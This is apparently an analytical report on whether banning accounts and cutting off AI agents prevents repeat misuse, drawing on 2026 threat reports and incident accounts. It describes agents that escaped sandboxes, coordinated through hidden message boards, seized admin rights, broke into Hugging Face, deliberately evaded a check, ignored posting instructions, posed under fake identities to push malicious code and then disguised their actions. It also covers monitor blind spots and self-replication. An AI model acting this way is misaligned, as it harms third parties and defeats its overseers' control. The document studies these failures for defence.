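The virology platform is a case of both re-entry and displacement. Some of its users were researchers who wanted help with a grant application for work that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Anthropic's filter blocked those requests even before the ban. After the ban, the developer changed the platform to send biology requests that Claude would refuse to other models with weaker restrictions. But the ban did not cut the platform off from Claude. Its customers could still reach Claude, and the virus research continued, with Claude helping to edit the written results.

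In Mali and Yemen, the users hardly needed to regain access after a ban. The Malian consultant had used Claude as an engineering team to design a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. A ban could stop further design work, but it had no effect on the software he had already delivered.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes the return of "Stop News", a covert influence operation from Russia that the company had disrupted the year before. The operators were again writing articles for the same fake news outlets, though they generated far fewer images. OpenAI adds that scam centres very often try to restart after a disruption, and that they change some of their behaviour to avoid detection. "Very often" is not a rate, but it suggests that scam centres treat bans as a routine interruption to their business.

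Some actors misuse models from more than one company. An influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 came from the same actor as "A2Z", which OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. In 2026, OpenAI warned Anthropic about an actor who had returned to ChatGPT, which led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. Bans may have pushed these actors to another company, but they may also have used both services from the start. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) observes that actors may use different models at different stages of their work.

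The same report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan an influence operation against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but status reports that the user later asked it to edit suggested that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

### Stolen and resold access

Account bans work poorly against attackers who use other people's accounts. Criminals apparently affiliated with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private, stole AI access keys from companies they had broken into. They used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Separately, a French-speaking hacktivist relied entirely on stolen keys for a month-long campaign against 42 organisations connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14 of them.

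Anthropic points out that an attacker can sell a stolen key, use it to get computing power at another company's expense, and hide behind it, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. The provider has to separate the attacker's requests from the owner's before it knows that anything is wrong. Cancelling the key is then the right step, but it disrupts the victim's work. If somebody stole the building-supplies firm's key, cancelling it would stop the invoice agent until the firm installed a new key, while the thief would lose nothing he had paid for.

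Resold access also separates the misuser from the account. Okta, which sells login and identity software, looked at services that offer AI models for 70% to 90% below the normal subscription price. These services keep their prices low partly by registering fraudulent accounts to collect free trials and sign-up credits. They pool the accounts and send each customer's request through one of them. A configuration mistake at one service revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active.

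When a provider bans an account in a reseller's pool, the customer may not notice. Some resellers use gateways that connect to several providers' models, which reduces the disruption when an account closes, and some offer customer support if service fails. The ban is therefore unlikely to deter the customer, who loses nothing, although the reseller has to replace the account.

Okta found these services through advertisements on underground forums and messaging platforms, and it describes them as a fraction of the market. It sells the sign-up controls it recommends, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Many customers of such services may only want access that is cheap or otherwise unavailable to them, so the 881 users are not necessarily all criminals.

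### How much of the time is a banned actor active?

Suppose a provider takes *d* days to detect and ban an account, and the actor then takes *r* days to get another one working. Each cycle lasts *d* + *r* days, and the actor is active for *d* of them:

share of time active = *d*/(*d* + *r*)

| Time to detection | Time to replacement | Share of time active |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | None, because a spare account is ready | 100% |
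| 20 days | 1 day | 95% |
| 20 days | 3 days | 87% |
| 20 days | 20 days | 50% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 50% |
| 2 days | 20 days | 9% |

The stolen key worked for about three weeks, which gives a rough value of *d* in one case. If the attackers had needed one day to find another key, they would have been active 95% of the time. Alibaba had a second pool of accounts, so its replacement time was close to zero. Under those conditions, faster bans do not reduce the share of time an attacker is active until the spare accounts run out.

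The share of time an actor is active depends only on the ratio of detection time to replacement time. If detection takes 20 days and replacement takes one, the provider can cut the active share from 95% to 50% by detecting accounts within a day, or by making each replacement take 20 days, for example through identity checks. This is also why a provider might delay a ban. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before it acts, instead of banning them one by one. If waiting until day 30 lets the provider close every spare account as well, and the actor then needs 30 days to rebuild, the active share also falls from 95% to 50%. If the investigators miss another pool of accounts, the delay gives the actor ten extra days of activity.

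Faster detection raises an actor's costs even when it leaves the active share unchanged. To maintain 20,000 accounts, a network has to replace 1,000 a day if each lasts 20 days, and 4,000 a day if each lasts five. The business stops being worthwhile if replacement accounts cost too much, but neither provider publishes their price.

The active share doesn't measure how much harm an actor can do while active. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud system in about three hours. An actor who is active for only two days in every 22 has time for several such attacks. Repeated interruptions should do more to disrupt slower work, such as building an audience for fake news sites.

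### What takedowns outside AI achieved

Researchers have better evidence on booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which knock a victim offline with a flood of traffic. Customers pay a few tens of dollars a month. Police have repeatedly shut booters down, and researchers can use sensors across the internet to count the attacks without relying on figures from the police or the sites.

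*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) uses five years of such measurements to compare the number of attacks after each police action with the number that earlier trends would predict. Closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly, but broader actions had more effect. Attacks fell for 13 weeks after a large hacking forum closed its market for booters. An FBI operation in December 2018, which combined takedowns with arrests, cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

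*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Collier and colleagues, 2025) examines a larger campaign that began in December 2022. More than half of the sites that police seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day. All of those seized in the second wave came back, typically within two days. But the returning sites had 80% to 90% fewer visitors. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40% for about six weeks at most, although the active-share formula predicts that the takedowns would achieve almost nothing. The second wave had little effect.

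The difference arises because a booter needs customers, who have to find its new address and trust it. An AI reseller also depends on customers, so taking down the reselling service could do more damage than banning accounts in its pool. A fraudster who works alone has no customers to lose, and his new account works as well as the old one. The effect on AI resellers would probably be short, as it was for booters, because in both markets the demand remains and new sellers can enter cheaply.

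Evidence from online platforms is more encouraging but incomplete. In 2015 the discussion site Reddit closed several communities for harassment. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) examined over 100 million posts and comments to see what members of two of these communities did next. More accounts than expected stopped using the site, and those that stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. The communities they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful. However, the study followed accounts, so a person who came back under a new name would count as having left. Reddit also closed whole communities rather than banning individuals.

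*Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) studies people who return after being banned. The researchers collected 8,551 pairs of Wikipedia accounts, each with a banned account and a later one by the same person. The new accounts tended to resemble the old ones in their usernames, page edits and language. This supports the providers' practice of building detection around an actor's habits, which are harder to change than an email address. The study can't measure what share of banned users return, because the researchers started with people Wikipedia had caught returning.

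### Are bans worth it without a recurrence rate?

Bans help even when some actors return. They interrupt work in progress, sometimes at an early stage. Anthropic banned a French advertising company running about 70 fake news sites that had not yet built a real audience. It also banned the builder of a commercial surveillance platform while the project was still a pilot. Investigations that follow a ban can uncover linked accounts and lead to tips for other companies.

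It's harder to show that bans weaken the actors who return. When "Stop News" came back, its main Africa-focused account on X had only 172 followers, and its posts got almost no response. A French government agency found that the operation's use of AI-generated images had fallen sharply after Meta and OpenAI published reports on it. That fits the idea that exposure hurts an operation. But the original operation may never have been very successful, since researchers later found that its supposed partnerships with British websites were probably fictional.

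The strongest argument for bans is that casual offenders may give up after losing one account. Very little is known about these offenders because threat reports concentrate on unusual cases. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found, rather than typical misuse. These cases will include more determined actors than the average ban does, so they may make bans look less effective than they are.

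The effect of bans depends heavily on the mix of casual and determined offenders, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 people. 900 are casual offenders, who have a 10% chance of returning after each ban, and 100 are determined offenders, who have a 95% chance. Each new account lasts 20 days before the provider finds it.

| Group | People | Chance of returning after each ban | Average number of later accounts | Total days of later misuse |
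|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 900 | 10% | 0.11 each | 2,000 |
| Determined | 100 | 95% | 19 each | 38,000 |

Bans usually work in the sense that more than 80% of the people banned never come back. But the determined tenth account for 95% of the misuse that follows, so the 80% doesn't measure how much misuse the provider has prevented. The provider would still be right to keep banning people, because otherwise the casual offenders would carry on as well.

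Providers don't publish real return rates to replace these invented ones. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but it didn't say how many it had seen return. It would be useful if providers tracked everyone they banned in a given month and reported how many returned within, say, six months, how long they took to return, and how long the provider then took to find them.

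Even that would be a minimum, because a provider has to recognise a returning actor to count one. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes an X account that posted one operation's cartoons and had also shared images from an operation OpenAI had reported the year before. OpenAI judged this overlap insufficient to establish that the two operations were connected. If the same people were behind both, a count of returning actors would miss them.

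## Did misuse recur after developers cut off their own agents in 2026?

A developer should find it easier to prevent repeat misuse by its own agents than a provider does with a banned fraudster, whom it must identify and trace. The developer controls the agents' weights, credentials and machines, and keeps the logs. OpenAI and Anthropic both withdrew access from their own agents in 2026 after serious incidents. All were cases of overreach, in which no person directed the harm.

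Evidence about whether cutting off an agent prevents repeat misuse comes only after the developer resumes the work, because an agent that isn't running can't misbehave.

### The message board that came back

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, computer environments closed off from the rest of its systems. In spring 2026, many of these sandboxes shared a server from which agents could download software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on 12 May an agent left a note on the server asking other agents to upload a missing file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. In late June, agents taking a hacking test gave themselves administrator rights over the server.

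OpenAI could have withdrawn access earlier. One of its teams noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. The agents continued until they overloaded the server, which went down late on 4 July.

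On 5 July OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It built a replacement without the old message board, stopped giving new workloads the credential that agents had shared, and blocked the weaknesses it had found. The replacement came online early on 6 July, and the first three recorded attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had started a new message board on the rebuilt server.

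The withdrawal lasted about a day once work resumed. It did remove the agents' administrator rights, which they regained only on 13 July, through a different weakness. Nobody can say how much worse July would have been without the rebuild, because OpenAI had no comparable group of agents still working on the old server.

By 13 July the agents had also broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold solutions to their test. They ran code on 41 of its production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Lemieux and Abouzeid estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

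The rebuild failed mainly because OpenAI had diagnosed a compromised server and repaired it, while the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents were cooperating through it. The test stayed the same. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board, so agents had the same reason as before to look for help.

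The model stayed the same too. The research model behind most of the intrusion had trained during the weeks when agents could reach the board and the internet. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate and for probing their surroundings. In the terms used for the invoice agent, the July rebuild relied on incapacitation, with very little correction, and it left open other ways of doing the same thing.

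### The leftover key

OpenAI did not yet know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it had no reason to withdraw anything more. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that the earlier agents had left in storage and used it to make themselves administrators again. Shutting down the first model would not have prevented this, since the new agents needed only the key material.

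A monitoring alert went off at 12:03 that day, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and created a new administrator account. Responders deleted the account about eight hours after the agents created it.

The withdrawal that followed was much broader. On 20 July OpenAI ended six processes agents had started, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. It blocked the hacking test completely and at first cut off outbound network access for all research workloads of this kind. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every workload using that family of research models, and OpenAI locked away the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it.

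On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which had been handling a small amount of traffic. The announcement may well have been accurate about the model it described, but OpenAI needed more than a week to find all the versions, even though it owned every machine involved.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but staff had an alert two weeks before the breach and decided not to stop the test. A change in the default response may matter more than an earlier alert, because OpenAI now expects teams that receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

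The other claim comes from experiments. When OpenAI ran the hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is better evidence than the sequence of events because it compares agents on the same test with and without a change. But it supports correcting agents through their environment, and has little bearing on revocation. A hundredfold reduction could also still leave a problem. If it applied equally to the 700 agents in the attack, about seven would still have taken part, and on 10 July a single agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials and posted them for all the others. Seven agents would, however, have had far fewer discoveries to share.

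### Two pauses and a restart

In August, OpenAI widened the withdrawal, which had covered one family of models, to include much of its research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI had also stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and let them resume one workload at a time.

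While work was on hold, the company isolated untrusted code more strictly, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced standing permissions, and rewarded honest and authorised behaviour at more stages of training. It also extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity.

On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI says it contained the incident, and it paused training and internal use of its most capable models.

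In September, another OpenAI agent crossed the same kind of boundary, two months after the first broad containment and one month after OpenAI announced stronger isolation. OpenAI had already locked away the main model from July, so the September incident does not show that the same model repeated its misuse. The harm appears to have been much smaller, since OpenAI has described nothing in September comparable to the break-in at Hugging Face. That could be because the new safeguards limited the damage, because responders acted sooner, or because this agent had a different goal. OpenAI introduced its measures together, so we can't tell from the outcome which of them helped.

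Work resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes moving training and testing to offline environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the restarted training has no internet access.

| What OpenAI withdrew | When work resumed | Next known escape to the internet |
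|---|---|---|
| 5 July: the agents' credentials and the old server | 7 July | 8 July |
| From 20 July: a family of models, then many research workloads | In stages, with no single date | 20 September |
| 20 September: training and internal use of the most capable models | 1 October | None in the news reports of 23 and 24 October |

The growing intervals look encouraging, but the last one is too short to be strong evidence of improvement. If such escapes happened at random about once every two months, the chance of none in the 22 days from 1 to 23 October would be about 70%, even if OpenAI had improved nothing. At that rate, the chance of none in six months would be about 5%.

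Before restarting training, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and says it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

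This kind of test produces many escape attempts in a few days, so it reveals more about a sandbox than weeks of ordinary work would. It also suggests that the protections in place before the pause had serious gaps. It can't show whether agents have become less inclined to escape, because the attacking agents were told to try.

On 22 October, the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several vulnerabilities from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. If an agent can hide its actions from the monitor, the absence of alerts is weaker evidence that it behaved.

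### A suspended model that got its access back

OpenAI had already suspended and restored another agent, apparently with a better result. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes this agent, a research model built to work on its own for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In limited use inside the company, it often kept trying to get around restrictions where earlier models had given up.

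In one case, the model was working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only in an internal chat, but the competition's rules called for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then submitted its method to the competition's public page. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen it, so taking away the agent's access could not make the method secret again. A series of later record entries built on the method, including one by a competing model, Claude Opus 4.7.

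In a separate case, the model found that other systems had private solutions to its problem and tried to get them. After a check blocked its first attempt, it deliberately evaded the check.

OpenAI paused access to the model after incidents like these. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and let users see more of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something unacceptable. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to review it.

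OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. In its 20 July post, it said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

Unlike the July rebuild, this withdrawal gave OpenAI time to change the model as well as its surroundings, and to test the changes before it restored access. That may well be why the result was better. But OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions it replayed or how many had taken place since the restart, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. OpenAI also acknowledges that replaying a session won't always lead the model to try the same action again.

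A "low severity" rating can understate what an agent tried to do. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. In another, it tried without good reason to enter machines belonging to other OpenAI employees, and failed. These cases did little harm, but the first shows that luck can affect a rating based on the outcome. An operator deciding whether to restore an agent's access would also want to know what the agent attempted.

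OpenAI published this favourable account on the same day that it linked its other agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, which had gone on for days without the company recognising it. The account may still be accurate, because OpenAI was watching the long-running model more closely than its research tests. But the phrase "we have not observed" is only as reliable as OpenAI's monitoring.

### Incidents found later and incidents that happened later

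Anthropic's incidents occurred in hacking exercises that an outside partner had built. The Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open, and the models reached the systems of real organisations. In the most serious case, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to get into a real security company's database. Each incident involved a single instance working for roughly 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic found no coordination between instances.

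Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some training environments, and later resumed most of this work. It described three incidents in July and a fourth in September, but the fourth came from older transcripts that its first search had missed, so it does not show whether misuse recurred after the pause.

Since July, OpenAI has reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. The same caution applies to these disclosures, because nobody can tell how many of the actions came before or after a withdrawal without the date of each one.

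Differences in disclosure also distort comparisons between companies. Lemieux and Abouzeid's record contains only incidents that somebody noticed and chose to publish, and most of it comes from the developers. A company with few published incidents may have well-behaved agents, poor monitoring or a reluctance to publish. OpenAI cautions that its reports don't reflect how often misalignment occurs.

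### Do 30% and 80% show that the models were corrected?

Anthropic has more direct evidence because it recreated its incidents and tested other models in them. Newer models acted harmfully in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Recreating the incidents let Anthropic compare rates of harmful behavior without waiting for another accident.

A fall from 80% to 30% is probably too large to be chance, unless Anthropic did very few runs. The newer models behaved better in that situation, but the reason is unclear. They may differ from Mythos 5 in training data, general ability and skill at recognising a test, as well as in any training aimed at this behaviour. To show that a specific correction worked, Anthropic would need to compare two versions of the same model that differ only in that correction. The pause could at most have given the company time to make such a correction.

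Another Anthropic experiment comes closer to isolating a cause. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but it treated being able to reach the company's systems as permission to attack them. When researchers changed only the model's environment, adding signs that the attack was unauthorised, it attacked significantly less often. Clearer limits on what an agent may access therefore seem to correct part of the problem.

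Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it attributed the incidents more to the set-up than to the models, partly because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that this reasoning had been biased towards that convenient belief. Closing the open connection would have fixed the problem if the connection had been the whole cause, but if the models also tend to explain away signs that a target is real, they could do so wherever they have legitimate internet access.

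Even if the improvement is real, a 30% rate of harmful results is far too high for an operator to rely on the model to avoid harm. The table assumes that runs are independent.

| Runs in the same situation | Chance of at least one harmful run at 80% | Chance at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% |
| 3 | 99% | 66% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 97% |

These percentages apply to a situation that had already gone badly wrong, with an open internet connection and no product safeguards, so they don't predict how often the models cause harm in ordinary use. They show why a developer should keep such agents offline while it works on the models, since a partial correction delays the next incident but hardly changes whether one occurs over enough runs.

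### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Most of these cases lack a count of the runs without incident, but the UK government's AI Security Institute supplied one for a hacking evaluation. It ran the evaluation 122 times between 25 and 28 July, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off, both deliberately. Agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of the runs (8%).

| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions |
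|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 |
| All others | 44 | 0 |

If the 122 runs were a random sample of similar runs, the true share with such actions would probably be between about 5% and 14%. That range can't be assumed to hold for agents in general, because the safeguards were off and a mistake in some prompts led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. However, some agents behaved the same way when their instructions were correct.

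Mythos 5 overstepped its limits in exercises by Anthropic's partner and in the institute's runs, so stopping it in one place would not have stopped it in the other.

In the most serious run, an agent researched the maintainers of a real open-source project and created several fake identities to persuade one of them to approve malicious code. When somebody challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, which prevented any harm.

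The agent considered a new identity but apparently did not adopt one, and a challenge is milder than a revocation. The institute's runs also can't show whether misuse recurs after a withdrawal, because they include no later period in which agents got their access back. The episode is still relevant to account bans because the person behind a banned account normally arranges the return, whereas this agent thought of using a new identity during a single task, without a person suggesting it. If the project had blocked only the account that submitted the code, the agent would have kept its other identities, its internet access and its reason to continue.

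## What changes when copies of the agent can run elsewhere?

The invoice agent runs on a model that many other customers use. When the building-supplies firm ends the agent's process and cancels its credentials, the model's weights don't change. Anyone with access to them can start a copy, meaning another instance of the same weights. Whether the revocation affects that copy depends on where it runs and what it can reach.

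### Five ways back

A sanctioned agent, or the operator behind it, can return in five ways.

| Form of return | What the original revocation still reaches | Who could stop the return |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh instance on the same service | The cancelled credentials, and any restriction on the firm's account | The firm or the model's provider |
| A new account with the same provider | The cancelled credentials, but not the new account | The provider, if it connects the two accounts |
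| Another provider's model | The cancelled credentials; the first provider's ban has no effect | The second provider, or the services the agent calls |
| Downloaded or stolen weights | The cancelled credentials | Whoever controls the machine, or the services the agent calls |
| An agent that copies itself | The first process and the cancelled credentials, but not other secrets the copies carry | The owner of each machine that a copy reaches |

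The firm can choose not to start a new instance. A new account is harder to stop because the provider has to recognise the person behind it, and people use networks of replacement accounts to avoid being recognised.

An operator who moves an agent to another provider keeps the surrounding software, with its instructions, memory and tools, and connects it to a new model. That model has different weights, so it isn't a copy of the old one. The move removes any fault in the old weights, but a dishonest clerk, a fraudster's note in memory or an excessive permission remains.

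The developers of an open-weight model publish its weights for anyone to download. People can run the model without a company serving it, so there is no account to suspend. The same would be true of a closed model whose weights were stolen, although the largest models need expensive hardware.

In the last form, the agent copies itself, so nobody needs to arrange its return. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself, including its weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision.

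*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a similar loss of control across three kinds of system: those in which one organisation governs every agent, those that several organisations run under shared rules, and open environments with no central authority. At each step, parties other than the organisation that deployed the agent hold more of the controls. The finance manager can stop Thursday's new instance herself, but she cannot control a computer in another country that runs a downloaded model.

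### The price of coming back

The threat of revocation outweighs a gain *g* only if *g* < *pV*, where *p* is the chance of losing access and *V* is the value of that access. This assumes that the agent stays out for good. If it can return, it has two options after somebody catches it. It can give up, which costs *V*, or it can pay a re-entry cost *k* and do without access worth *ℓ* in the meantime. It will choose the cheaper option, so the condition becomes

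*g* < *p* × min(*V*, *k* + *ℓ*).

In the earlier example, *V* was 990 and *p* was 0.3, which gave a threshold of 297. Suppose a new account costs 5 and takes a day to set up, and a day of access is worth 10. An agent that is caught now loses 15 instead of 990, so the threshold falls to 4.5.

| What happens after detection | Loss | Largest gain the threat can outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never returns | 990 | 297 |
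| It pays 5 for a new account and loses one day | 15 | 4.5 |
| It switches at once to a spare account that cost 5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| It pays 5 and waits 30 days for full access | 263 | 79 |
| Re-entry would cost 2,000, so it gives up | 990 | 297 |

Better detection barely helps while re-entry is this easy. Even if the provider caught every violation, the threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 15. The agent now has reason to take the gain of 250 that it previously had reason to pass up, and it can do so again under a new name.

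Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, add that a good record also increases what an agent can steal. In their model, an agent with a better and longer record attracts more business. At any time it can steal some of the money customers have entrusted to it and start again from a weaker position. If customers entrust it with an amount *B*, it can steal a share *s* of that amount or earn a fee on it at rate *f*. With no deposit at stake, stealing pays more today than honest work whenever (*s* − *f*)*B* > *k*.

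A hypothetical bookkeeping agent handles €20,000 for its customers, could steal 90% of it, and earns a 1% fee. It would gain €17,800 more by stealing than from the fee. If re-entry costs €500, theft is more profitable unless the agent's existing reputation is worth at least €17,300 more in future business than a fresh start. As its reputation grows, the agent has more future income to lose but also more money within reach. A long clean record is therefore less reassuring than it looks if the agent can discard its name. The model is theoretical and doesn't show how often real agents face this choice.

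### Why newcomers have to pay

Treating every newcomer with suspicion makes re-entry less attractive. This is unfair to honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick proved in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999; journal version 2001) that a community can't do much better when its members can freely replace their names.

The model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, the players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gains 1. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each period, a share *α* of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Players can look up what each name has done, but they can't tell whether a new name belongs to a new player.

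If players can't change their names, they can sustain almost complete cooperation by cheating anyone who broke the rules in the previous period. This fails when players can change names freely, because a cheater can come back as a newcomer. Players could in theory deter cheating by agreeing that everybody will stop cooperating for good after any act of cheating, but then a single mistyped command or malicious player would end cooperation for the whole community.

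The remaining solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by accepting that established players will sometimes cheat them. A cheater who changes names has to go through this again, which removes the advantage of changing. If a share *α* of players leaves each period, the community loses a share *α*/(2 − *α*) of the value of full cooperation. When *α* is 10%, established players need to cheat in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers, and the loss is about 5.3%. Friedman and Resnick prove that if turnover is below 30%, no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes.

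The central assumption fits AI agents well, since a new name is easy to get and an honest new agent can't prove that it isn't a returning offender. Johnson's scheme imposes a form of dues by requiring a minimum number of interactions from new agents. The 30-day wait in the table above is also a form of dues, and it raises the threshold from 4.5 to 79.

The model's assumption that players stay long enough to benefit from having paid dues fits less well. The loss from dues is only about 0.5% with 1% turnover, but 14% with 25% turnover. An invoice agent that exists for a single session would always be a newcomer, so dues would be paid every day without the agent ever becoming established. Dues would make sense only if they applied to something that lasts, such as the operator's account.

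In the model, a player also gains only 1 more by cheating than by cooperating, whereas an agent with a bank credential could take €20,000 in one payment. Dues large enough to outweigh that gain would keep out many honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick find the same problem with entry fees, because a fee high enough to deter wealthy players from cheating can exclude poorer ones.

### One actor behind many names

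The dues model gives each player one name at a time, but an operator can run many agents at once. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examined whether a computer network can tell that two names belong to different participants. In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as many.

Suppose an online marketplace for bookkeeping agents has no trusted body to certify identities and can judge agents only by their messages. It could try to confirm that the agents are distinct by giving each a task that requires a minimum amount of computing power, or by letting accepted agents vouch for new ones. Douceur shows how a single actor can defeat either check.

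| Check | What one actor can still do |
|---|---|
| Each name must prove that it has a minimum amount of computing power | With 50 times the minimum, present 50 names |
| The names take this test at different times | Reuse the same machine for any number of names |
| Ten accepted names can vouch for a new one | Get ten names accepted, then vouch for any number of others |
| A hundred participants test names without coordinating their timing, and ten can vouch | Present ten names with only the minimum computing power |

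Without a central authority, the marketplace would need participants with nearly equal resources, and everybody would have to test all names at the same time. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large system.

AI agents make the problem worse because each copy can hold its own conversations and complete its own work, so a test of skill would not tell the copies apart either. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) concludes that nobody can enforce an instance's uniqueness without tying it to particular hardware.

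Reputation systems for agents already face this risk. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for open registries of AI agents, has been running on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026 and lets agents leave feedback on one another. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements by Xiong and colleagues that put the median network fee for submitting a feedback record at $0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0042 on BNB Chain, another blockchain. At those prices, an operator could give a new name a good reputation by submitting a thousand records, which would cost $55 on Ethereum or about $4 on BNB Chain.

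Running many names also weakens some kinds of dues. If the dues are a 30-day wait, an operator can register 20 agents today and have all 20 ready in a month. When the marketplace expels one, another can take over immediately, so the operator loses only the price of a name. Dues that the operator must pay for each name, in money or lost business, are more effective because 20 names cost 20 times as much as one.

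Despite Douceur's result, Anthropic and OpenAI have some protection against duplicate accounts, because each is a central authority on its own service and can ask for a payment card or proof of identity, though fraudsters may supply false ones. The result is a greater obstacle for open markets and for agents that run on their operators' own machines. It concerns names under common control, so the building-supplies firm and the plumbing wholesaler are not carrying out a Sybil attack if they use the same model, even though their agents may have the same faults.

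### The same fault in every copy

Otsuka and colleagues point out that two deployments of the same weights are the same model, even if they behave differently. So a weakness in the weights is present in both, although different instructions or filters may prevent it from causing harm.

Suppose 10,000 copies of the invoice agent's model each read the fraudster's PDF, and the hidden text fools a copy 5% of the time. On average, 500 copies make a wrong payment. If one firm revokes its agent's access, the other 9,999 copies are as vulnerable as before.

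Retraining can reach far more of the copies. Suppose the developer serves 8,000 of them and the other 2,000 run on downloaded weights. The developer trains the model to ignore hidden text, which lowers the failure rate to 0.5%, and replaces the old version on its service.

| Copies | Wrong payments before retraining | Wrong payments after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 that the developer serves | 400 | 40 |
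| 2,000 on downloaded weights | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 500 | 140 |

Retraining prevents 72% of the wrong payments, and most of those that remain come from copies the developer can't change. The developer could publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. A firm whose agent was misled by hidden text has good reason to update, if it hears about the problem, while a fraudster who uses the model to write fake invoices has good reason to keep the old version. So downloaded weights limit correction most when the operator is causing the harm.

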